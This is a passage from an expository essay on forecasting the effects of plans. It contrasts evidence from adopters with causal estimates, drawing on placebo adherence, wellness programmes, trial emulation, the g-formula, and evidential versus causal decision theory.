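To measure the gap, we need cases where we know both forecasts. A placebo provides one, because taking it faithfully should not in itself affect whether a patient lives or dies. The Coronary Drug Project tested several drugs in 8,341 men who had already had a heart attack and who enrolled between 1966 and 1969. At each visit a clinician inspected the man's pill bottles to see how much he had taken. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* reports that about a third of the placebo group took less than 80% of their medicine. In 1980 the project's researchers reported that men who had taken their placebo faithfully were more likely to survive than those who had not.

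The men on clofibrate, one of the drugs in the trial, show how easily this could mislead. James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data* reports that 15.0% of the men who took at least 80% of their clofibrate died within five years, compared with 24.6% of those who took less. With only these two figures, one might suppose that taking the drug properly prevents well over a third of deaths. But 18.2% of the whole clofibrate group died and 19.4% of the whole placebo group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (Other accounts give 20.0% and 20.9%.)

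All of the men had started the plan, but they differed in how well they kept to it. To qualify for the trial, they had taken at least 80% of their placebo doses for two months, so a large difference appeared even among men who had already shown some reliability.

Illness could explain part of it, since a man whose health is failing may stop taking his pills. Character is probably involved too. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* describes another trial, in which women who took less than 80% of their placebo died at 1.56 times the rate of the others. It also mentions a study in which people who took their placebo faithfully had fewer motor vehicle and workplace accidents. Careful habits could explain all of this fairly naturally, but illness seems unlikely to.

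The researchers of 1980 adjusted for many factors that predict death and could not remove the difference. In 2016, a reanalysis by Murray and Hernán cut the difference in five-year survival from 10.9 percentage points to 2.5 (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 7.0). Much of the improvement came from using measurements made during the trial as well as at the start. They weighted each man by the inverse of the probability that a man in his condition would keep taking his pills, just as one can weight surviving firms by the inverse of the probability of adoption. In *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (2018), they disagree with people who took the 1980 result as evidence that no adjustment could ever make patients who follow their treatment comparable with those who do not.

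In the 2018 paper, Murray and Hernán followed the 2,787 men on placebo from visit to visit. In their main model, the difference in the risk of death was 9.6 percentage points before adjustment, 1.5 after adjustment for 39 characteristics recorded at the start, and 0.01 after they added the later measurements. Other versions of the model gave final figures between −0.7 and 4.5. These results are encouraging for anyone relying on records, but the interval around 0.01 runs from −12.2 to 13.2, so it does not rule out a difference as large as the original one. The 2016 interval does rule it out. Murray and Hernán also knew that the answer ought to be about zero, but someone assessing an untried plan has no such check.

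### A wellness programme at a university

Workplace wellness programmes are plans in the more ordinary sense. Employers offer them hoping to improve employees' health and save on medical costs, and employees choose whether to take part. Jones, Molitor and Reif (2020), in *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, set one up so that they could estimate its effect twice, once from random assignment and once from employees' own choices.

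In 2016 the researchers invited 12,459 employees of the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign to join a study, and 4,834 joined. They randomly assigned 3,300 of them to a treatment group, which could join the programme, and the other 1,534 to a control group, which could not. The programme consisted of a health screening, a questionnaire about habits, and activities such as tai chi and weight management classes. Employees got paid time off to attend and cash for completing each step. In the first year, 56% of the treatment group completed the screening and the questionnaire.

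In the 13 months before the programme existed, these participants had spent $115 a month less on health care than the rest of the treatment group, in which average spending was $479. They were also 9 percentage points more likely to have taken part in a local running event. They were less likely than others to have had very high medical costs, but also less likely to have had none, so the difference was not simply one between healthy and unhealthy people.

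Jones and colleagues then analysed the first year as if they had never run an experiment. They compared participants with non-participants, adjusting for controls that an algorithm picked from a large set that included earlier spending and survey answers about health and work. Participants still spent $104 less a month. Anyone with only the records would have concluded that the programme saved a good deal of money.

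To use the random assignment, the researchers compared the whole treatment group with the whole control group and scaled up the difference to allow for people who had not taken part. On this estimate, the programme raised participants' spending by $52 a month, with a standard error of $59, so it may well have had no effect. The 99% confidence interval narrowly excludes the other estimate, a saving of $104. The two estimates differ by $156 a month, about a third of average spending. Participants were also 2.4 percentage points more likely to enter a running event that spring, even after adjustment, whereas the experimental estimate was that the programme made them 1.1 points less likely to enter one.

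Both estimates are for people who were willing to take part. Reluctant employees might respond differently, so the effect of making everyone take part could differ from both estimates. The people who volunteered for the study also had lower medical costs than those who did not, so even the randomised result may not hold for the whole workforce.

The direction of the bias depended on the outcome, because choosing to take part was evidence of lower medical costs but also of lower productivity. Before the programme began, participants were more likely than other employees to have taken sick leave and less likely to have worked more than 50 hours a week.

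An employer may care more about who joins the programme than about what it does for them. Jones and colleagues calculate that the programme would have paid for itself without improving anyone's health if it had raised the share of employees who resemble the participants by 4.3 percentage points. After 30 months, they found no sign that it helped the university keep such employees, and their design could not show whether it helped recruit them.

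Jones and colleagues' adjusted comparison of participants with non-participants agrees with earlier studies of the same kind, and they take this as a sign that those studies have the same bias. This bias cannot fully explain the favourable results in the literature, because their confidence intervals for medical spending and absence from work also rule out 21 of 22 estimates from earlier randomised trials, in which participants did not select themselves. They suggest that journals may have been more willing to publish favourable results.

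### Reproducing trials from records

People cite the placebo and wellness results because the estimates from records were so far off. RCT-DUPLICATE is an attempt to measure how accurate such estimates can be under good conditions. In *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, Wang and Schneeweiss describe how the project tried to reproduce 32 trials of medicines, 30 complete and two still running, from insurance claims. For each trial, the researchers matched the patients, treatments, outcome and follow-up period as closely as the claims allowed.

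*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a review of this and similar work, reports a correlation of 0.82 between the project's estimates and the trials'. The correlation was 0.93 among the 16 trials that could be reproduced most closely with the claims data, but the project's researchers defined that group after seeing the results.

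There was little sign of a consistent error, which a high correlation can hide. Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*, examined 29 of the pairs and found an average difference of 0.002 in the logarithm of the hazard ratio, which measures how much a treatment changes the rate at which an event occurs. Individual pairs agreed less well, with differences spread about 1.9 times as widely as chance alone would produce.

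Heyard and colleagues found that three features of the trials could account for almost all of the extra spread. Some trials started treatment in hospital, which insurance claims do not record. Some made patients stop a medicine they were already taking, unlike in ordinary practice. Others tested slow-acting drugs, which patients outside a trial tend to stop taking too soon. If this is right, much of the disagreement had little to do with why patients chose their drugs. For example, replacing an old medicine with a new one is a different plan from adding the new one to it. But they picked the three features from ten by comparing 1,024 models on 29 pairs, and they describe the work as exploratory.

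Agreement is weaker over a wider range of studies. Across 106 pairs of trials and emulations, nearly all about drugs, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.58 between the two estimates. It rose to 0.83 among the 62 pairs in which the emulation followed the trial's design closely. On average the emulations were again about right, with effect estimates 0.97 times those of the trials, and in 83% of the pairs the two estimates were within a factor of about 1.4 of each other. Results in cancer research look poorer. *Target trial emulation in oncology* reports that only 9 of 21 emulations both gave an estimate inside the trial's confidence interval and agreed with the trial on statistical significance.

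In all the pairs that Wang and colleagues reviewed, the trial was published before anyone tried to reproduce it. The analysts could therefore have known what result to expect, as Murray and Hernán did with the placebo. Wang and colleagues also mention an older comparison by Hemkens and colleagues, which covered 16 studies of routine health records published before the corresponding trials. Those studies markedly overestimated the benefits of treatment. They also used less careful designs, so it is unclear how much of the improvement since then came from better methods and how much from knowing the trial's result.

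These figures are not a reliable guide to the usual size of the gap, because the project's researchers chose trials that insurance claims had a good chance of reproducing, and they measured the gap that remained after careful adjustment. A forecaster who only looks at how adopters fared should expect a larger error. Wang and colleagues also left out behavioural, lifestyle, policy, financial and educational interventions, partly because these depend so much on their setting. Wellness programmes are among these interventions, and in the Illinois study adjustment removed only a small part of the bias. For a single decision, such as whether to dismiss a particular chief executive or declare a no-fly zone, nobody can run a trial, so forecasters have to estimate the gap by reasoning about why the adopter might act.

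## Plans with several steps, and different ways of bringing them about

The men in the Coronary Drug Project all started the same course of pills, but only some kept taking them. People can abandon any plan with more than one step partway through, and the results of the early steps influence whether they continue. The people who finish a plan are therefore rarely a fair sample of those who began it.

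Suppose a rescue plan has two steps. A firm renegotiates its debts, then opens a new line of business a year later. After step one, things go well with probability 0.6. Boards take step two with probability 0.9 if things have gone well and 0.2 if they have not. A plan with both steps succeeds with probability 0.9 after a good start and 0.5 after a bad one. A thousand such plans would divide as follows.

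| Start | Step two | Plans | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Taken | 540 | 486 |
| Good | Not taken | 60 | |
| Bad | Taken | 80 | 40 |
| Bad | Not taken | 320 | |

Of the 620 completed plans 526 succeed, a rate of 0.85. If boards always carried out both steps, the rate would be

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74.

Records of completed plans make the plan look better than it is, because boards abandon most of the plans that begin badly. Those that begin badly make up 40% of all plans but only 13% of completed ones.

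The evidential forecast given adoption is different again, because a plan counts as adopted once someone starts it. If every abandoned plan counts as a failure, 526 of the thousand adopted plans succeed, or 0.53. An insurer who hears that a firm has adopted the plan should expect a 0.53 chance of success, while a board that is certain to see the plan through can expect 0.74. The figure of 0.85 is no use to either of them. Choosing the firms by lot would not help, because in this example the firms that begin the plan are no different from the others, and the selection happens after adoption.

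Whether a later step is taken is also evidence about how the earlier ones went. An outsider who sees this board take step two can raise their probability of a good start from 0.6 to 0.87, and one who sees the date pass without it should lower theirs to 0.16. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (Goldman, Geib and Miller, 1999) includes both kinds of inference in a model of how a program could work out what someone is trying to do. In its example, a space station operator opens a panel and starts a generator, which could be part of a plan for more power or for more oxygen. The longer he goes without starting the oxygen generator, the more likely it is that he wants power. But if the program takes a step on his behalf, that step is not evidence about his goal, and the model treats it as an intervention in Pearl's sense.

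### The g-formula

The result of step one is a confounder for step two because it influences both whether the board takes step two and whether the plan succeeds, so the analyst needs to adjust for it. But this result is also an effect of step one, so ordinary adjustment would remove some of step one's effect from the estimate.

The epidemiologist James Robins worked out a solution in *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies* (1986). He studied industrial workers, for whom each year in the job is another step. Ill workers tend to leave, so the workers most exposed to a poison are those healthy enough to have stayed. Standard methods can then underestimate the harm whether or not they adjust for leaving. Robins reanalysed the deaths of copper smelter workers exposed to arsenic and found that arsenic raised both overall and lung cancer mortality, effects the standard methods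 had failed to detect.

His *g-formula* follows the plan forward in time. With a₁ and a₂ for the two steps, z for the result of step one and y for success,

P(y | do(a₁, a₂)) = Σ_z P(y | a₁, z, a₂) P(z | a₁).

The success rates come from plans with the same steps and the same intermediate result. Back-door adjustment would weight them by how common each result is overall, but the g-formula weights them by how common it is after step one. For the rescue plan this gives the 0.74 above. If some circumstance c at the outset influences the first step, the formula averages over that as well:

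P(y | do(a₁, a₂)) = Σ_c Σ_z P(y | c, a₁, z, a₂) P(z | c, a₁) P(c).

Longer plans add one such factor for each new set of observations.

An invented example in Shinozaki and Suzuki (2020), *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*, shows how much the weights can matter. A cohort of 15,000 people has two chances to receive a treatment. In between, some of them develop a risk factor, here called a symptom. It appears in 60% of people who missed the first treatment and 20% of those who had it. People with the symptom are more likely to get the second treatment and more likely to have a bad outcome. Because the data are invented, they include each person's outcome under every plan, so the true risks are known.

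| Treatments | True risk | Raw risk in the records | Risk after ordinary adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Second only | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| First only | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The raw figures rank the worst plan first, and ordinary adjustment ranks the best plan last, slightly behind no treatment. Ordinary adjustment goes wrong because it gives the symptom a weight of 0.48, its frequency in the whole cohort, under every plan, although only 20% of people would have it after the first treatment. The g-formula uses 0.20 for plans that include the first treatment and 0.60 for the others, and recovers all four true risks.

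Real treatments often have this structure. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives the example of zidovudine, an HIV drug. A patient's count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, helps predict whether he will receive the drug and whether he will survive. Earlier doses of the drug also change the count.

The problem Robins described has also persisted in studies of workers. In *How to identify the healthy worker survivor effect empirically*, Picciotto, Kelly-Reif and colleagues (2026) examined 13,215 people who had worked in American sterilisation plants that used ethylene oxide, an irritant gas that causes cancer. Workers with more exposure in one year were more likely to leave in the next, and those who stayed longer were less likely to die of breast cancer or of cancers of the blood and lymph. Picciotto and colleagues conclude that earlier studies of these workers,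 including those that adjusted for length of employment, underestimated the danger. The direction of the bias seems well supported, although the link between length of employment and cancers of the blood and lymph was not statistically significant. Its size remains unknown, because they did not apply the g-formula and no method can derive the size from these associations.

### When the records are enough

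The two-step formula is correct only if the analyst has recorded the right observations. *Probabilistic evaluation of sequential plans from causal models with hidden variables* (Pearl and Robins, 1995) gives a graphical test for this that takes the steps one at a time. For each step, the analyst deletes the arrows out of it, which leaves only its back-door paths to the outcome. The analyst also deletes the arrows into all later steps, because the plan will fix those steps. The step passes if it is then independent of the outcome, given the earlier steps, the observations already used for them, and some further set of recorded observations that the step does not affect. If every step passes, the g-formula with those observations gives the causal forecast for the whole plan.

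Their example concerns AIDS patients who receive two doses of bactrim, a drug that prevents a lung infection called PCP and may also prevent death in other ways. Doctors base the first dose on the patient's history of PCP, which is not recorded for analysis, and the second on the first dose and any PCP since. The patient's underlying immune status, also unrecorded, affects both PCP and survival. An analyst wants to know how patients would fare if doctors gave two fixed doses regardless of PCP.

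For the first dose, the remaining path to survival is

first dose ← earlier history → PCP ← immune status → survival.

Two arrows meet at PCP, so the path is blocked and the first dose passes with no adjustment. For the second dose, the path

second dose ← PCP ← immune status → survival

is open, and the analyst has to hold PCP fixed to block it. Doing so opens a route through the earlier history, but that route also runs through the first dose, which the analyst holds fixed as well. Both doses therefore pass, and the causal forecast is the two-step formula above, with z for PCP.

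The test works even though nobody recorded the reason for the first dose, because the graph has no arrow from PCP to survival. Leaving out that arrow reflects a medical judgement that PCP does not itself kill patients, because doctors can treat it effectively. If PCP did kill patients, the path from the first dose back to the earlier history and on through PCP to survival would be open. The analyst could not close it by adjusting for PCP, which the first dose affects, so the test would fail and the records could not answer the question.

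In longer plans, choosing a set of observations that passes the test at one step can leave no set that passes at a later step. Pearl and Robins prove that this never happens if the analyst chooses a set with no unnecessary observations at each step, so the analyst doesn't have to try every combination. When a plan fails the test, its effect can sometimes still be derived another way.

### Plans that respond to what happens

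After a bad start, a sensible board would change course if it had a better option. Suppose it could sell a division instead of opening a new line of business, and that this succeeds with probability 0.6 after a bad start. The plan to expand after a good start and sell after a bad one then succeeds with probability

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78.

This is 4 points better than always expanding. But anyone who compared it with the 0.85 for completed plans would wrongly think that the freedom to change course made things 7 points worse.

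To forecast such a plan, the analyst replaces the fixed second step in the g-formula with a rule g(z), which gives the step to take after each result:

Σ_z P(y | a₁, z, g(z)) P(z | a₁).

The records must include some firms that sold a division after a bad start, and those firms must not differ from the rest in any unrecorded way that affects success.

When there are hidden causes, the records may not be enough to forecast what a plan will do. Tian (2008), in *Identifying Dynamic Sequential Plans*, gives a method for deciding when they are. The analyst first redraws the graph as it would be under the plan, replacing the arrows into each action with arrows from the observations that the rule uses. Next, the analyst lists the observations that can still influence the outcome in the new graph, directly or through the actions. Finally, the analyst tries to work out, from the records, the joint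 probability of the outcome and those observations when someone fixes all the other variables from outside. If that is possible, averaging over the observations, with the actions that the rule prescribes, gives the forecast.

The method turns the problem of predicting a responsive plan's effects into one about fixed interventions, for which complete algorithms already exist. Tian proves that a plan's effects can be computed whenever the plan passes the method's test, and conjectures that they can't be computed otherwise. Pearl had suggested computing the effects of the actions for each combination of the observations that the rule uses. Tian shows that this can require more than is necessary, because some observations may guide only an action that does not affect the outcome.

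In the bactrim example, the method shows that an analyst can use the records to predict how patients would fare on two fixed doses, but not how they would fare if doctors adjusted the second dose according to whether the patient had developed PCP. Predicting the results of adjusted doses requires knowing how the first dose changes the chance of PCP. The analyst cannot learn this from the records, because patients on different first doses had different histories, and those histories also affect PCP. This isn't a problem for fixed doses, because PCP has no influence on survival when the second dose doesn't depend on it.

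This limit is serious because the plan people would want to follow is often a responsive one. In this case, a simple remedy is to record the history that doctors consult. Tian notes that if the records include everything that directly influenced the actions, they are enough for any plan whose rules use only recorded observations.

### What counts as making someone adopt a plan

So far the do-operator has set adoption without anyone having to bring it about. In practice someone must order, persuade or pay a board to adopt the plan, and these methods may have different effects.

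In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines use total cholesterol to explain the difficulty. In their invented example, total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Each can be high or low, and total cholesterol is medium if exactly one of them is high. The risk of heart disease is 0.8 if only LDL is high and 0.1 if only HDL is high. A doctor who sets a patient's total cholesterol to medium could therefore produce either risk, depending on the diet or drug. Their figures also imply that people who happen to have medium cholesterol get heart disease at a rate of 0.61, because nearly three-quarters of them have high LDL. An evidential forecast would use that rate, which is wrong whether the doctor's intervention leaves only LDL high or only HDL high.

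A randomised trial would not expose the problem, because it would measure only the effect of the diet the researchers chose. It would not show that another diet with the same effect on total cholesterol would have given a different result. Something like this seems to have happened. According to *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), researchers used diets to change total cholesterol, and some experiments found that higher levels reduced heart disease while others found the opposite.

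The ambiguity is harmless if every way of carrying out the intervention has the same effect. In a second version of Spirtes and Scheines's example, the risk depends only on total cholesterol, so every way of reaching a medium level gives a risk of 0.3. A modeller can also limit the ambiguity by stating how people will carry out the intervention. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) requires this, and gives the example of a doctor who prescribes only diets with similar effects on LDL and HDL. A model that uses total cholesterol will make smaller errors about those diets than about diets in general.

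Like total cholesterol, "the firm adopts the plan" summarizes several underlying variables, including the directors' commitment, what suppliers believe and how much cash the firm has. Each way of securing adoption changes these differently. Directors who are ordered to adopt the plan may do the minimum, but if a regulator orders every firm in an industry to adopt it, suppliers cannot take adoption as a sign that any one firm is in trouble, and may keep delivering. Persuasion may make directors more committed, but the evidence that persuades them, such as a forecast of falling sales, may also lead them to cut other spending. Paying the firm to adopt the plan gives it money that helps it survive whether or not the plan works. In a causal graph, this adds an arrow from the payment to survival that bypasses the plan.

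If a forecaster doesn't specify how the plan would be brought about, his forecast can also become impossible to refute. Suppose he forecasts that 77% of firms would survive if made to adopt the plan, a regulator orders them to adopt it, and only 60% survive. He can reply that the order also demoralised the directors, so it did more than make the firms adopt the plan. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, illustrate this with a dialogue. Sofia claims that A causes B, and tells Omar that if he sets B to 5, A will not change. Omar does something that sets B to 5, and A changes. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well, and accepts his experiment only when he finds an action that leaves A unchanged. An experiment chosen this way would agree with her prediction even if B caused A.

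Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if only actions that behave as the model predicts count as interventions, then every model that fits the ordinary data passes every experiment. They also prove that any rule for matching actions to interventions that avoids this circularity must lack at least one of four properties they consider desirable. So a forecaster should say beforehand which actions count as making a firm adopt the plan, and accept the results of those actions as a test.

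### Trying to adopt a plan

Some steps are outside the adopter's control. The directors of a British company can propose a voluntary arrangement, but the creditors decide whether to approve it. Proposing an arrangement has a different effect from approving it, so a forecaster needs to know which effect to estimate.

Suppose half of the companies that might propose an arrangement are basically sound and half are weak, and that creditors can tell which is which. Creditors would approve 90% of proposals from sound companies and 30% from weak ones. A sound company's probability of survival is 0.9 with an arrangement and 0.8 without one, and a weak company's is 0.5 with an arrangement and 0.1 without one. A rejected proposal does no harm.

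| Forecast | Probability of survival |
|---|---|
| Given that creditors have approved an arrangement | 0.80 |
| If someone made creditors approve every arrangement | 0.70 |
| If every company proposed one and creditors voted as usual | 0.555 |
| If no company proposed one | 0.45 |

Approval of a plan adds 25 points, but proposing one adds only 10.5. Multiplying the 25 points by the overall chance of approval, 0.6, gives 15, which is still too high because creditors mostly approve plans from the companies that gain least. Directors who don't know how creditors see their company should use the 10.5-point figure when deciding whether to propose a plan.

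Plans often include steps such as "win the contract" or "recruit a better finance director", which are results, not actions. If a forecaster assumes the adopter can bring about such a result at will, the forecast leaves out the cases where the attempt fails. It also leaves out what failure would indicate about the adopter, since a firm that cannot recruit anyone good may be in worse condition than it appears. It is safer to forecast the attempt, and to let its success depend on the same circumstances that affect everything after it.

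### Effects on willing adopters and on everyone else

Even with a single way of securing adoption, a plan can help some adopters more than others. In the earlier example of a thousand firms, the rescue plan raised the chance of survival by 20 percentage points for firms in crisis and 5 for other firms, an average of 11 across all firms. But 84% of adopters were in crisis, so the average effect among adopters was about 18 points. Among firms that did not adopt the plan, the average effect would have been about 7 points.

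To estimate the plan's effect among adopters, an analyst has to estimate only one survival rate instead of the usual two: the rate adopters would have had without the plan. Their rate with the plan, 0.57, is already in the records. If crisis is the only confounder, the rate without the plan is the average of the survival rates for non-adopters in crisis and not in crisis, weighted by the share of adopters in each condition. This comes to 0.39. The raw comparison was wrong because it used the non-adopters' overall rate of 0.82 instead.

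A government that intends to require every firm to adopt the plan needs the average effect across all firms, which is 11 points, provided that required adoption works as well as voluntary adoption. If it is deciding whether to close a voluntary scheme, it needs the effect among firms that use the scheme, which is 18 points. If it is deciding whether to extend the plan to firms that have declined it, it needs the effect among those firms, which is 7 points. A board that knows its own firm is in crisis should use the effect for firms in crisis, which is 20 points, rather than any of these averages.

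The difference between these effects can be small. In another invented example from Shinozaki and Suzuki, 460 of 1,240 people take a harmful drug. The drug raises their risk of disease by 12.4 percentage points and would raise the risk in the whole group by 13.7. The raw difference in risk between people who took the drug and people who did not is only 1.4 points, so in this case confounding matters far more than the choice of group.

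A subsidy or an advertising campaign makes adoption more likely but not certain. Its effect depends on the people who adopt because of it, and they may differ from both existing adopters and the rest of the population. *Calibrated Bayesian Inference for Stochastic Intervention Effects* (2026) estimates how average LDL cholesterol in a population would change if doctors became more likely to prescribe statins, drugs that lower it. The estimated reduction is smaller than the roughly 39 mg/dL that treatment commonly produces in trials, as expected, because many people's treatment would stay the same. *gfoRmula*, a software package for longer plans, can also handle rules that depend on what each person would have done anyway, such as raising the dose only for patients who would otherwise take too little.

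## Which forecast a decision maker should want

A board follows *causal decision theory* when it compares what would happen if it adopted a plan with what would happen if it did not. This is the view that one should choose the act that one can expect to bring about the best results. The rival view, *evidential decision theory*, is that one should choose the act whose performance would be the best news. Both theories rank acts by expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, but they use different probabilities.

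Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write the two theories in a way that isolates this difference. Let k stand for the facts that an act a cannot influence, c for the facts that it can, and u for the value of the result. On the evidential view, the value of the act is

Σ_k P(k | a) Σ_c P(c | k, a) u(k, c, a),

and on the causal view it is

Σ_k P(k) Σ_c P(c | k, a) u(k, c, a).

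The evidential formula weights facts the agent can't influence by their probability given the act, while the causal formula weights them by their unconditional probability. The two forecasts for the rescue plan differed in the same way. If k is whether the firm is in crisis, and survival is worth 1 and failure 0, adopting the plan has an evidential value of 0.57 and a causal value of 0.77.

If a board already knows whether its firm is in crisis, this difference disappears and the theories agree. They can disagree only if the act would give the agent new evidence about something the agent cannot influence.

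### Newcomb's problem

The standard example of such a disagreement is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to his fellow philosophers in 1969. A person stands before two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person can take the opaque box alone or take both. Earlier, a predictor guessed what the person would choose. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected the person to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected them to take both.

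Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whatever people choose. The evidential values are

one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000,

two boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

On the causal view, the choice cannot affect what is already in the box. Let p be the person's probability that the million is there. Taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking both is $1,000 better whatever p is and however good the predictor is. On the evidential view, taking one box is worth more if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, which is barely better than chance.

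People who take one box usually leave with $1 million, and people who take both usually leave with $1,000. Evidential theorists ask causal theorists why they aren't rich if they are so rational. Causal theorists answer that the predictor rewards a certain kind of person, and that nobody can become that kind of person by turning down $1,000 after the predictor has filled the boxes. In *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, Stern sympathises with the causal side but finds this answer incomplete. He thinks everyone should agree that people can expect to be richer if they take one box, and that causal theorists therefore need to explain why people should take both.

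### A plan that restless boards adopt

Few decision makers meet such a predictor. A more ordinary example is the smoking lesion, which Stern calls "Big Tobacco's Dream" in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*. In this imaginary case, smoking is harmless, but a genetic condition makes people more likely to smoke and more likely to get lung cancer. Someone who would enjoy smoking is deciding whether to start. Smoking would be evidence of the condition, and so of cancer. That is a reason not to smoke on the evidential view, but not on the causal view, because abstaining would not change the person's genes.

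A plan can have the same structure. Suppose a firm can save $1 million by moving to cheaper offices, and the move has no effect on whether the firm survives. Some boards are restless and like both moving and risky ventures, which ruin half of their firms. Only a tenth of firms with calm boards fail. A thousand firms divide as follows.

| Board | Decision | Firms | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restless | Moves | 150 | 75 |
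| Restless | Stays | 50 | 25 |
| Calm | Moves | 50 | 5 |
| Calm | Stays | 750 | 75 |

Of the 200 firms that move 40% fail, against 12.5% of the 800 that stay. If every firm moved, or if none did, 18% would fail. Let failure cost $20 million. In millions of dollars, the values for a board that does not know its own temperament are:

| | Move | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 1 − 0.40 × 20 = −7 | −0.125 × 20 = −2.5 |
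| Causal | 1 − 0.18 × 20 = −2.6 | −0.18 × 20 = −3.6 |

Staying is better by $4.5 million on the evidential values, and moving is better by $1 million on the causal values. The causal advice seems clearly better, because a restless board that stays in its old offices will still be restless and will still pursue its risky ventures, but without the $1 million gained by moving.

### Boards that know their own motives

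Many evidential theorists agree that the firm should move, and argue that their theory gives the same advice once it takes account of what the board knows about itself. The best-known such argument is the *tickle defence*, which Ellery Eells put forward in 1982. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, explains it with the smoking case. The gene makes people smoke by giving them an urge, or "tickle", for a cigarette. Someone who has noticed the urge already has evidence that they carry the gene, and smoking gives them no more.

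Similarly, restlessness might lead boards to move only by making them keen on moving. Suppose that 240 of the thousand boards are keen, 180 of them restless and 60 calm. Five in six keen boards move, whatever their temperament, and boards that are not keen never move. This gives the figures in the table of firms. Three-quarters of keen boards are restless, among both those that move and those that stay, so 40% of their firms fail either way. A board that knows it is keen should be worried, but it has no reason to give up the $1 million, so under evidential decision theory it should now move.

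Vassend points out that evidential theorists who argue like this are in effect adjusting for a confounder. Keenness lies on the back-door path from the move to failure, and holding it fixed blocks the path. He interprets Richard Jeffrey's ratifiability requirement, another evidential proposal, in the same way. Under this requirement, people evaluate each act assuming they have already decided on one of them, and the decision then has the same role as the tickle.

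The defence depends on how well people know their own inclinations. A board that misjudges how keen it is on a plan can still learn something from its final decision. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, gives a case where even perfect knowledge of one's inclination isn't enough. If Newcomb's predictor responds both to people's inclinations and to whether they follow them, the final choice is still evidence about what is in the box.

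More evidence can even create a conflict between the theories. In the paper on exotic choice, Stern imagines Muggsy, who lives on a planet where two genetic conditions make people short. One also disposes people to smoke, and the other to get lung cancer. Muggsy is short and finds smoking unpleasant. If he abstains, he probably lacks the smoking condition, so his height is more likely to come from the condition that leads to cancer. Abstaining is therefore bad news, but only because he knows he is short. If he also knew whether he had the urge that the smoking condition produces, the conflict would disappear again.

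The tickle defence works for a keen board because the board already knows it is keen, so its decision to move is no further evidence that it will fail. An outside consultant who has only the table of firms can't use this defence, because she doesn't know which boards are keen. To her, a client that moves has a 40% chance of failing and one that stays has a 12.5% chance. If she ranks the options by these forecasts, she will tell her clients to stay, and each one that would otherwise have moved will lose $1 million without reducing its risk of failure.

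Evidential decision theory does not require her to do this, however. Under that theory, agents consider what their own acts are evidence of, and her act is to give advice. If she gives all her clients the same advice, that advice is not evidence about any client's temperament. About 18% of them will fail whatever she recommends, and those that follow her advice to move will save $1 million. So an evidential adviser can recommend the move, even without knowing her clients' motives, provided she does not treat a client's decision as her own.

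She could also ask each board how keen it is before telling it anything. For a keen board, both of her forecasts would then be 40%, and the saving would decide the matter. She would need honest answers from the board and records of how keen earlier boards were. A board has some reason to play down its keenness if it thinks an adviser will take it as a sign of recklessness.

### Paying for good news

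The tickle defence is of little use to evidential theorists who want to take one box, because in that case they accept the conflict with causal decision theory and think their own advice is right. The philosopher David Lewis objected in 1981 that their theory "commends the ostrich as rational", because it recommends acts for the news they bring. Isaacs and Levinstein report that Arif Ahmed, who defends taking one box, replies by distinguishing several senses in which a theory could resemble an ostrich. Some of these senses apply to every standard decision theory, and others don't apply even to evidential decision theory. In the sense he prefers, an ostrich would manipulate its beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that made everything seem fine. Evidential decision theory does not recommend the pill, because taking it is not evidence that everything is fine.

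Isaacs and Levinstein accept this reply about the pill, and also agree that Newcomb's problem does not prove Lewis's point. *Functional decision theory*, for example, also recommends one box, but does not choose acts for the news they bring. It asks what would follow if the agent's decision procedure gave a different output everywhere it runs. So Isaacs and Levinstein offer a new case. Captors toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, a light flashes red or green. The probability of red is 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make the light red in any later round. He then forgets what happened. He is certain he will make the same choice each time he sees red, and he now sees a red light.

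If John doesn't pay, his chance of torture is 0.9. If he pays, he will see either two red lights, the second meaningless, or a green light followed by a red one. The first sequence leaves his chance of torture at 0.9, and the second leaves it at 0.5 because the lights cancel out. He doesn't know which sequence he is in, so he must put the chance somewhere in between. Paying is therefore good news, and under evidential decision theory he should pay, although the coin has already landed and the dollar buys him nothing else.

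This looks like a mistake, but the argument depends on a disputed point about memory loss. Some philosophers think that John should learn from the light only that he sees red at least once. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that, on this view, paying does not lower his chance of torture and their argument fails. Ahmed's side can therefore answer the argument, but only by accepting a controversial view about evidence.

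### One rule, two views of choice

Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening*, argued in 1994 that much of this debate is misplaced. On their account, the two camps can accept the same rule and still give different advice, because they disagree about what happens when someone makes a choice. The argument has four premises:

1. A rational agent maximises conditional expected utility, as evidential decision theory says.
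2. The agent can condition either on an act or on an *intervention* that produces the act. An intervention here is a cause of the act that has no causes among the other variables in the graph and that settles what the act will be.
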